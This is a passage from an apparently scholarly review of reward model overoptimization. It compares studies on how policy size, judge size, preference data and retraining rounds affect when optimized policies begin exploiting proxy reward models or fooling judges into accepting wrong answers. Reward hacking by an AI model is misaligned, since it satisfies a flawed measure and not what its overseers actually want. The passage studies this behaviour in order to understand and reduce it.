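The larger policy did not peak at a much smaller KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had thought it might. A second comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The researchers suggest that this kind of training may work like Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior. A larger policy would then start from a better model of the human-written examples without exploiting the proxy any harder.

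In Raychev and colleagues' runs with thinking judges, larger policies tended to peak earlier. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy still reached the highest peak. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, as they suggest, but there was only one run per size. The early peak also didn't occur with an answer-only judge of the same size, so it can't be a general effect of policy size.

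Wang's experiment has no gold peak, because accuracy on new problems never clearly rose. The study instead tracks how often the judge accepts wrong solutions. The fooled fraction is the increase in this rate since the start of training, divided by the largest increase possible. In the table above, exploitation begins when this fraction reaches 0.3. At that threshold, the larger policy took longer to fool the 3-billion-parameter judge, and policy size made no clear difference with the 7-billion-parameter judge. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge in less than half as many steps. But the fooled fraction for this judge levelled off just below 0.5, and three of the four runs with the smaller policy never reached that threshold, so small differences in the final level can look like large differences in speed.

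### Comparing steps with KL divergence

Locating the peak by training steps or by KL divergence can lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of policy size. Gao and colleagues' larger policy had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one after the same number of steps, so if both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, the larger one probably peaked at a later step. However, Raychev and colleagues' larger policy peaked at an earlier step than their smaller one.

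The two studies could still agree in terms of KL divergence. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, the policies that peaked at steps 320 and 130 would have peaked at the same divergence if the larger policy's divergence grew about six times as fast. Raychev and colleagues' records can't be used to check this. Some of the surviving KL values were smoothed, some are negative, and the researchers could not fully reconstruct how earlier code had processed them, so they decline to use the values as a measure of distance.

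Even accurate KL values are of limited use for comparing models of different sizes, because each policy's divergence is measured from its own reference policy. If one reference model writes mediocre stories and another writes good ones, policies five nats from each have diverged equally but started at different levels of quality. Training steps aren't a common scale either, since one step can move models of different sizes by different amounts.

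The effect of model size can depend on the training algorithm, so studies that use different algorithms can reach different conclusions about whether larger policies are safer. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that gave the top reward to one exact refusal sentence. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO.

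A comparison of policy sizes should report the number of steps, the KL divergence, and the proxy score gain at which each policy's gold score peaks. If the larger policy peaks earlier on all three measures, the choice of axis can't explain the result.

### Absolute size and relative size

When researchers enlarge the policy and keep the judge fixed, they change both the policy's size and its size relative to the judge. Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy could have peaked early because it was large or because it was twice as large as its judge.

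Their sweep of judge sizes has the same ambiguity. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the peak gold rating was 1,488 Elo points with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Making the judge larger than the policy therefore still improved the result, at least as measured by the gold judge. Thinking judges also improved with size overall, but the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451).

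Raychev and colleagues summarize all 16 runs with a six-coefficient formula that has a typical error of 52 points. In this formula, each doubling of an answer-only judge's size adds about 145 points to the peak. The measured peak rose by 61 points from 4 to 8 billion parameters and by 170 from 8 to 14 billion, even though the second step is less than a doubling. With one run per size, the larger second gain could reflect a real acceleration or ordinary variation between runs.

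With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy paired with a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse, averaging 1,645 rating points over the run's five best checkpoints against 1,513. With thinking judges, the pairing with the larger judge did better, by 1,488 to 1,402. But a larger policy writes better stories even before optimization, so a higher rating doesn't mean that it exploited its judge less.

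Wang designed an experiment specifically to separate the judge's ability from the gap between judge and policy. If the gap determines how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge, then a judge with a bigger advantage should hold out at least as long. Two comparisons chosen in advance gave the opposite result:

| Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Steps until exploitation begins | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
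|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6.3 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.9 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.0 | 23 | 0.65 |

In each comparison, the policy whose judge was larger relative to it exploited that judge sooner and more often. In the first comparison, the earlier onset also holds when measured in KL divergence, with exploitation beginning at 5.0–7.3 nats for the 3-billion-parameter judge and 13.5–15.8 nats for the 7-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that relative size is not the only factor, but it covers one task and policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the data could not formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy, so the experiment hardly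 tests a weak judge with a strong policy.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of a judge's ability. Against the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, although all three judges have 7 or 8 billion parameters. This spread is about as large as the difference between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges. A trend fitted within one model family may therefore mispredict the fooled fraction for a model of the same size from another family.

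To tell absolute and relative size apart, researchers would have to vary the policy and proxy sizes independently. Suppose they train every combination of three policy sizes and three proxy sizes from one family. In each cell of this invented table, the first number is the gold peak in nats if only the proxy's size matters, and the second is the peak if only the ratio matters:

| | Proxy of 1 billion | Proxy of 4 billion | Proxy of 16 billion |
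|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of 1 billion | 10 or 20 | 20 or 40 | 40 or 80 |
| Policy of 4 billion | 10 or 10 | 20 or 20 | 40 or 40 |
| Policy of 16 billion | 10 or 5 | 20 or 10 | 40 or 20 |

The middle row shows the usual experiment, with one policy and several proxies, where the two explanations predict identical results. Each column compares policy sizes under one proxy. Gao and colleagues found nearly equal peaks across policy sizes, which fits the first explanation, but only over a fivefold range. If peaks did move earlier down a column, the cause could be either the policy's own size or its size relative to the proxy.

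The diagonal from top left to bottom right can separate those causes, because the policy and proxy grow together and their ratio stays at one. If only the ratio matters, the peak stays at 20 nats along the whole diagonal. Gao and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues scaled their policies along with their reward models, which is close to this diagonal. Larger reward models were more robust in those runs, which is evidence against the ratio being the sole cause, but shared errors make that result inconclusive. A stronger test would run all nine combinations on a task with an answer key.

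## Separating model size from training data

A larger proxy reward model usually differs from a smaller one in more than its parameter count. Its base model may have been trained on more text, and developers who can afford the larger model often collect more comparisons for it. If the larger proxy can be optimized further before true reward falls, any of these differences could be the reason.

### What changes along with size

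| Factor | Definition | How it can change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | Amount of text the base model learned from before reward training | Developers may train larger base models on more text |
| Comparisons | Labelled pairs used to train the proxy | Larger projects can pay for more labels |
| Prompts | Different prompts behind those pairs | New comparisons often come with new prompts |
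| Gradient steps | Updates to the proxy's parameters: comparisons × passes ÷ comparisons per update | More comparisons mean more updates, unless each update uses more of them |
| Source of the outputs | The models or people who wrote the compared outputs | A developer with a larger policy usually compares that policy's outputs |

The number of comparisons is a poor summary of the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on popular public preference datasets, individually and combined. None of these models outperformed the one trained on the project's own curated mixture, so adding pairs was not enough.

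A few relevant examples can also matter more than a large difference in model size. Bai and colleagues built detectors that used models' internal activations to flag harmful requests as unlike ordinary ones. Without any harmful examples, the best detector used a 52-billion-parameter model and ranked a random harmful request as more unusual than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time. A detector using a 13-million-parameter model reached 86% with ten harmful examples. Detecting unusual requests is easier than scoring answers, but data could also matter more than size in a reward model study if the larger proxies had more varied data.

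### What a fixed set of 90,000 comparisons controls

Gao and colleagues trained every proxy in their main runs on the same 90,000 comparisons, so the larger proxies had no advantage in labels, prompts or source of outputs. All the proxies also took the same number of gradient steps, because each made one pass over the data with the same batch size.

This design doesn't control what the base models learned in pretraining. It also measures the effect of size at only one amount of data. Suppose a large proxy reaches a gold peak of 1.5 with 90,000 comparisons and a small one reaches 1.0. In this invented example, the large proxy either learns as much from each comparison as the small one learns from ten, or it can represent preferences that the small one never could:

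| Comparisons | Large proxy | Small proxy, if it only learns more slowly | Small proxy, if it has hit a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 900,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The middle row is the same under both explanations. If the small proxy only learns more slowly, a developer can match the large one by collecting ten times as many labels, but if it is already as good as its size allows, more labels won't help.

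Training preference models of several sizes on much more data can help separate the effects of size and data. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs derived from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On test sets with well-defined answers, the harder the test, the larger a model had to be before scaling up brought any benefit. This fits the idea that small models hit a ceiling on some tasks. However, the paper measured loss on fixed pairs, which doesn't show how a policy optimized against these models would behave.

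### The 2022 data sweep

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. For reinforcement learning they used only a 12-million-parameter proxy, but for best-of-n they tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy stayed close to chance. Above that threshold, proxies of all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

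A size sweep at 2,000 comparisons would therefore have shown almost no benefit from a larger proxy, while the sweep at 90,000 showed a clear one. Larger proxies also improved faster, which is evidence against a simple head start in data, since that would keep the gap constant. The published trends in α and β can't settle this because the team averaged them over proxy sizes when plotting them against dataset size.

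Larger proxy reward models didn't pass the threshold with substantially fewer comparisons, which is surprising if they learn more from each comparison. The team warns that this result contradicts some of its other internal findings and may be specific to this setup.

The threshold could exist simply because a proxy needs a minimum number of gradient steps. To check, the team trained some proxies on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over and others on 8,000 different comparisons once. The losses are averages over proxy sizes, and random guessing gives 0.693:

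| Different comparisons | Passes | Comparisons processed | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.655 |

Three extra passes lowered the loss by 0.002 and didn't change the gold score. Using 6,000 new comparisons instead lowered the loss by 0.031 and gave substantially better gold scores. This is good evidence that the proxies needed new data rather than more updates. But the new comparisons may also have included new prompts, so the test doesn't show which of the two helped. It also covers only a narrow range of dataset sizes, which the team chose because performance rises sharply there. Extra passes over 90,000 comparisons might have a different effect.

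Gao and colleagues then hypothesized that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more comparisons. If so, a developer could judge robustness from the loss alone.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports what it calls weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. It plots validation loss against the gold reward of best-of-1,000, which is a single point on each proxy's curve. Two proxies could give the same gold reward at n = 1,000 when one has already passed its peak and the other is still improving. The validation pairs also came from the policy before optimization, so they don't test the proxies on the outputs that optimization later favors.

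### A limit set by comparisons and divergence

Aouad and colleagues proposed an explicit law for the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of all possible outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of these outputs relevant. A policy can use the labels of M comparisons and can move at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

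$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with K is the same σ√(2K) bound that supports using d as a measure of distance. The part with M comes from counting outputs. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and their labels carry no information about any others, so choosing an unlabelled output gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than pick the best relevant output in the comparisons, which contain at most 2pM relevant outputs on average. The highest of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the limit grows with the square root of log N.

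With σ = 1 and p = 0.001, the limits are:

| Comparisons | Relevant labelled outputs, at most | KL divergence at which data become the limit (nats) | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 30,000 | 60 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 300,000 | 600 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 3,000,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

To show that a policy can come close to this limit, the proof concentrates the comparisons on a few outputs. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to compare every pair among 774 outputs, which gives their complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K relevant outputs from the 774 and returns the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. When K and the amount of data are both large, its gain is roughly σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). This is lower than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2, because log √M is half of log M.

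The law also suggests that, once the dataset is large, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can optimize about 2.3 nats further, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. Calculating an actual stopping point would require p, which nobody knows for a real dataset.

This theorem explains why the gain levels off but not why it would fall. The proxy in the proof gives each output its expected gold reward given the labels, so any increase in proxy reward is, on average, also an increase in gold reward. In this theoretical model, optimization reaches a point where it can't help further, but it doesn't cause overoptimization.

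The model also leaves out the main thing a neural network does with preference data, which is to apply what it learned from some outputs to others. The theorem allows no gain on a prompt whose outputs never appeared in a comparison, but a real proxy can still be useful there if it has learned, for example, that people prefer working code. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized measure of how well the data carry over between prompts.

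### The experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons

The team tested the law on 1,000 English prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. About a third of the prompts concern coding. For each prompt, Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 600 outputs, which the team arranged in 300 pairs with no output appearing twice. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and the proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 of them.

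For each proxy, the team took the highest gold reward that best-of-n or reweighting reached on new prompts. It then fitted the curve a + b·f(M) to ten models of each size, trying four functions f. With clean labels, the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy gave these values of R² for best-of-n:

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The logarithm and its square root are indistinguishable here (adjusted p = 1.000 for the difference), as expected, since the two functions are nearly the same over this range. If both curves give the same gold reward at 600 comparisons and at 300,000, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They diverge beyond the data, and at 300 million comparisons the logarithm predicts a further gain of 1.11 times the measured rise, while its square root predicts 0.85 times.

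For the larger proxies, the square root fits better than the plain logarithm. In the reweighting runs at 4 billion parameters, its R² is 0.970, compared with 0.963 for the logarithm, and the adjusted p-value for the difference is 0.002. All four comparisons between the two functions at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters are significant at the 5% level. The tests almost certainly pair results across prompts, since ten models alone couldn't produce p-values as low as the 4 × 10⁻³⁰ reported against the straight line. If so, the square root would probably also fit better on other prompts, but it might not with a retrained set of proxies.

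Even a perfect fit would provide little evidence about the mechanism in the proof. The test outputs were responses to new prompts, so almost none had appeared in a comparison, and the theorem's model would predict no gain. The pairs also differed from those in the proof. When each output appears in only one comparison, a winner's expected reward is only 0.56σ above the mean, however many pairs are added. The measured growth must therefore come from the network's ability to generalize, which the theorem doesn't describe.

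### Comparisons, prompts and steps rise together

In this experiment a larger M always meant more prompts and more gradient steps. The team used 300 comparisons per prompt, took 600 comparisons for each update and made a single pass over the data:

| Comparisons | Prompts | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,800 | 16 | 8 |
| 38,400 | 128 | 64 |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

log M is always 5.7 more than the logarithm of the number of prompts and 6.4 more than the logarithm of the number of steps. The fitted curve has a free intercept that absorbs these constants, so the R² is 0.990 whichever of the three logarithms is the predictor. A researcher could therefore publish the same plot as a scaling law for prompt diversity or for training time.

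At the left end of the curve, a proxy with M = 600 has learned from two prompts and received one update. With the team's optimizer and learning rate, that update moves each parameter by only about 0.00001. The proxy's poor performance could therefore reflect too few comparisons, too few prompts or too little training. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that the number of updates didn't limit performance in their setup, but this may not hold for a model that has received only one.

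The ten points are also less independent than ten separate training runs would be. The prompts arrive in a fixed order and the learning rate never changes, so a proxy trained on 38,400 comparisons is the same as the 300,000-comparison proxy after 64 steps, if both start from the same parameters. Unlucky starting parameters or an unusual early batch could affect the whole curve. The team also chose the learning rate in trials with 75,000 comparisons, or 125 steps, and a higher rate might have helped the shortest runs.

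Several conclusions survive:

- With this recipe, returns diminish quickly. Each tenfold increase in data adds roughly the same amount of gold reward, or slightly less than the previous one.
- Growth in proportion to M or √M fits badly. This holds whether the cause is comparisons, prompts or steps, because all three grow in proportion.
- Proxies of different sizes can be compared fairly at a given M, as far as the reward training data are concerned, because they saw the same comparisons in the same order. The R² values don't provide this comparison, since they measure how well each curve fits and not how high it is.

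The experiment can't isolate the effect of adding comparisons. A developer with a budget for 30,000 more labels could collect 300 for each of 100 new prompts or three for each of 10,000. The fitted law gives the same forecast for both, but the experiment only tested the first approach.

### Static accuracy as a common yardstick

If size, prompts and steps are so hard to separate, it would be convenient to skip them and compare proxies by static accuracy. This works perfectly in the idealized case where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Let s be the share of any gain in proxy score that is a real gain in gold score. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation between s and the accuracy A numerically, but it also has a simple formula:

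$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

| Static accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

In the team's experiments, a proxy's accuracy wasn't enough to determine how good it was to optimize against. Some proxies departed from the predicted relation, even though the reward models were all the same size. If accuracy were enough, two proxies with 80% accuracy would be equally good, whatever their size or data.

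The choice of test prompts also matters. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and the result of optimization was 0.61 when the team measured accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.29 when it measured accuracy on chat prompts. For PPO on mathematics prompts, the correlation was only 0.15 even when accuracy was measured on the same kind of prompt. A larger proxy trained on more varied prompts could therefore look better or worse than a smaller one depending on the test prompts.

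A reward model's accuracy also changes as the policy does. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a small simulation where each output is a point on a plane and the true reward is a known function. The reward model was accurate on the first policy's outputs, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. A test set drawn from the first policy would have given the same high accuracy throughout.

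*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that higher scores went with better PPO results only among weak reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. This doesn't prove that they were equally robust, since PPO runs that stop early may never move the policy far enough from its starting point for their differences to appear. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO used. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy that started from a different base model.

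### Which errors matter

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but some mistakes barely affect training and others even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, at a rate equal to

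$$\pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right)$$

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. Common outputs therefore change faster than rare ones.

Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 30%, an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 1%, and otherwise gives answers worth 0. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the excellent answer's rises at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, about 12 times slower. Training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0 avoids this, because only the excellent answer is then above average. The policy reaches the best answer sooner with this proxy, even though the proxy's static accuracy is lower.

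Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very improbable outputs have little effect on this kind of training. The result requires the outputs' initial probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so it covers fewer outputs as training gets longer. It doesn't apply to best-of-n, where a large n can select an output that the reference policy almost never produces. The same proxy can therefore be safe in a short reinforcement learning run and fail under best-of-60,000.

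The team designed accuracy measures that weight errors by their likely harm. These measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Raychev and colleagues found a case in which further training made a judge more accurate but less useful. They saved a thinking judge with 4 billion parameters at several stages of its training and used each version to train story-writing policies:

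| Judge's training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The study's gold judge rated the policy trained with the 79.2%-accurate judge above the one trained with the 82.3%-accurate judge. The two training judges had the same size, base model and answer format, so none of these can explain the reversal. But there is no sign that the team repeated the policy runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

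A short calculation in the paper shows how such a reversal is possible. The size and direction of the policy change caused by a wrong verdict depend on the pair being judged, so two judges with equal error rates can push the policy in different directions. Training also discards a pair when the judge's verdicts in the two orders cancel out, so judges differ in which pairs they keep as well as how they label them.

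The study's larger comparison, between answer-only and thinking judges, is harder to interpret because only the thinking judges were trained by reinforcement learning. The training method alone can make a large difference. Thinking judges with 4 billion parameters reached 64.7% accuracy when fine-tuned on reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% when trained by reinforcement learning. To find out whether reasoning itself makes a judge worse to optimize against, researchers would also need to train answer-only judges by reinforcement learning.

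Static accuracy is still useful for rejecting proxies that score close to chance and for roughly comparing proxies that share a base model, prompts and training method. A common measure would be most useful for comparing proxies across sizes and datasets, but static accuracy is least reliable there.

### A crossed design

Separating the factors requires runs in which one changes while the others stay fixed. Five training recipes would go a long way:

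| Recipe | Prompts | Comparisons per prompt | Total comparisons | Passes | Comparisons per update | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 1 | 600 | 50 |
| B | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 1 | 600 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 10 | 600 | 500 |
| D | 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 | 1 | 600 | 500 |
| E | 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 50 |

Recipes A and D follow Aouad and colleagues' design, in which everything grows together. Comparing A with B shows the value of more varied prompts for the same number of labels. Comparing A with C shows the effect of additional steps without new data, and D with E shows their effect when data are plentiful. B and E have the same prompts and number of steps, so a difference between them would come from the additional comparisons on each prompt. Since E averages over more comparisons in each update, researchers should tune the learning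 rate separately for every recipe.

Training proxies of three sizes with each recipe, with three random seeds, would take 45 reward models. Best-of-n keeps this manageable because all the proxies can score the same pool of outputs, so researchers need to compute the gold scores only once. If the advantage of large proxies shrinks between A and D, more data can partly substitute for size. If it grows, small proxies are probably approaching the limit of how much they can improve with more data.

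The amount of pretraining and the source of the outputs each need separate runs. Researchers can vary the amount of pretraining without changing model size by starting from intermediate pretraining checkpoints, which some open model families publish. They can vary the source of the outputs by keeping the same prompts and replacing half the outputs with a stronger model's.

The same runs would test whether static accuracy is a good measure of a proxy. Researchers could measure each proxy's accuracy on ordinary outputs and on outputs selected by strong optimization, then compare proxies that reached the same accuracy with different model sizes and amounts of data, such as a small model trained on 300,000 comparisons and a large one trained on 30,000. If their gold rewards peak at different heights or distances, the accuracy score doesn't capture everything that matters for optimization.

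## Reward models that are retrained during optimization

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers train a proxy reward model once, then optimize policies against it until quality falls. Developers often optimize for a while, collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on them, and optimize again. This process is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

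If a reward model is trained only on the initial policy's outputs, its training data contains few very good answers. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of these methods, this is why the model's scores can become unreliable as the policy improves, and why several projects have collected new human labels in every round.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta built 15 successive versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each version, the team collected new conversations and preference labels, retrained its reward models, and used them to train the next version. An overoptimization curve measured with a fixed proxy reward model covers at most one round of this process.

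### The predicted gain from extra rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to calculate what retraining should achieve. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d from the reference policy in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round. Each round covers a distance d/k, so by the formula it gains

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, adding up k such gains gives

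$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

Splitting a run into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward that a single run over the same distance would reach.

The calculation assumes that the coefficients α and β stay the same in every round, so that each new proxy is as good a guide from its starting point as the first proxy was from the reference policy. It also assumes that distances are additive, so that four rounds of length d/4 leave the policy at distance d from the reference policy.

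With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, values invented for illustration, a single run peaks at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. Splitting that distance into more rounds gives:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 2.79 |

Four rounds more than double the gold reward, because retraining replaces each proxy while returns are still high. The policy could also go further, since each round has its own peak at d = 7.4. Four full rounds would reach d = 29.6, or about 870 nats, with a gold reward of 2.96.

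The extra term contains β but not α. Gao and colleagues interpret this to mean that retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar outputs but does not reduce the ordinary proxy noise that lowers α.

Each doubling of k adds the same amount to the predicted reward, so the prediction has no upper limit. This can't be right, and it follows from the formula's infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance, which they leave for others to find. They calculated the whole result from single-round curves and ran no experiment with several rounds.

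### Four rounds with a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports an experiment in which reward models were retrained during optimization. The gold model was the 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm reward model that Coste and colleagues had used. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

In each of the four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the team trained a proxy from the same starting checkpoint for five passes over the data. The team then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty, scoring it every 300 steps on 2,000 other instructions. Nearly every configuration had eight random seeds, more than most studies in this field use.

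The team compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

- For the preference data, a proxy could learn from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of all rounds that kept the dataset the same size.
- For the reward, the policy could train against the latest proxy, the average or minimum of all proxies' scores, or a single proxy made by averaging the parameters of all of them.
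- For the starting policy, each round could begin from the reference policy, from the previous round's final policy, or from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters.

Keeping all the data and restarting from the reference policy worked best. Continuing from the last policy, with sampled data, worked worst. The study presents gold scores as curves against KL divergence, which developed as follows:

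| Round | Restart from the reference policy, keep all data | Continue from the last policy, sample the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gold score falls below zero beyond about 200 nats | Same |
| 2 | Higher, with a smaller proxy–gold gap | Overoptimizes again and does not recover |
| 3 | Higher again, by a smaller amount | Average never rises above zero |
| 4 | Small further gain, and positive even at high divergence | Average never rises above zero |

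The zero point is arbitrary, so a negative score alone doesn't mean that a policy has become worse than the reference policy, but the shape of the curve clearly shows the collapse in the first round.

Keeping all the data helped most between 50 and 200 nats. No method of combining the 70-million-parameter proxies did better than using only the latest one. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or taking the minimum improved results substantially. By the fourth round, both methods did nearly as well as keeping all the data. Blended starting policies improved steadily, but blending couldn't correct the runs that had overoptimized most.

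Some overoptimization remained in every configuration after four rounds, and part of it was not visible in the average scores. In every round, the full distributions of standardized proxy and gold scores first converged, then moved apart again at high KL divergence.

Further rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. In the study, a reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it leaves it unchanged. Known proofs of convergence to a stable model assume that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, which is not generally true of PPO.

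### Why the experiment doesn't test the formula

Gold reward rose over the rounds, as Gao and colleagues predicted, but this is weaker support than it seems. In the best configuration, each round restarted from the reference policy, so the four rounds were separate runs rather than stages of one long run. If α and β had stayed constant, all four curves would have been identical. The improvement from round to round therefore reflects a change in the coefficients, which the formula assumes are constant.

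Retraining failed when each round continued from the last policy, which is closer to the formula's setup. This failure is also consistent with the formula. A round that goes more than 2.7 times as far as its peak ends with a loss, and repeating such rounds multiplies the loss. The first round went well past its peak, so later rounds started from a damaged policy. The study attributes the failure to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which left later rounds little to select from.

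New comparisons can also become less informative as a policy's answers become less varied. If half of the answers contain lists, about 500 of 1,000 random pairs compare an answer with a list to one without. If 95% contain lists, only about 95 of the 1,000 pairs do. A proxy trained on the latest data alone may then learn little about whether lists are good, which is one plausible reason keeping the old comparisons helped.

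Keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds also increased the dataset from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, past the threshold of about 2,000 in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so some of the gain could come from having enough data. But the two methods that kept the dataset at a constant size also improved greatly over the first round, which is good evidence that fresh outputs help even without a larger dataset. Training a proxy on 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the amount of data.

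The formula predicts most clearly that more frequent retraining is better. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found the opposite when it varied the retraining interval from 25,000 to 100,000 training samples, with the longest interval giving the highest gold score. But its method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, without collecting new labels, and gives more weight to outputs that the current policy has made more probable. Each retraining also reset the network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward, and the researchers suspect that this harmed training when the intervals were short.

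A direct test would keep the total distance and the total number of labels fixed, divide them among one, two, four and eight rounds, and start each later round from the policy the previous round produced. If the formula is right, each doubling of the number of rounds should add the same amount of gold reward. Each round would have to stop before its gold reward peaks, or the test would mostly measure recovery from overoptimization in earlier rounds.

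### Which policy to measure distance from

With a fixed proxy, the reference policy is the obvious starting point for measuring KL divergence. After several rounds of retraining, KL can be measured from at least two policies, the original and the one that began the current round. If the policy moves 10 nats in each of four rounds, a study can accurately report 10 nats every time, although the final policy may be much further from the original.

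How much further depends on what each round changed. Suppose outputs have several independent, normally distributed features, and optimization shifts their averages without changing their spread. For each round of 10 nats, d is 3.2, so the four distances add up to 12.6. The actual divergence from the original policy can be very different:

| What the four rounds do | KL divergence from the original policy | d |
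|---|---|---|
| Shift one feature in the same direction each time | 160 nats | 12.6 |
| Shift a different feature each time | 40 nats | 6.3 |
| Shift one feature up twice, then down twice | 0 nats | 0 |

Only the first row satisfies Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add. They based it on how KL divergence grew in single runs, where the policy seemed to keep moving in the same direction. But a new proxy is useful largely because it stops rewarding whatever the old one overrated. If the new proxy makes the policy undo an exploit, the policy turns back and the distances no longer add, so the assumption is least plausible when retraining works well.

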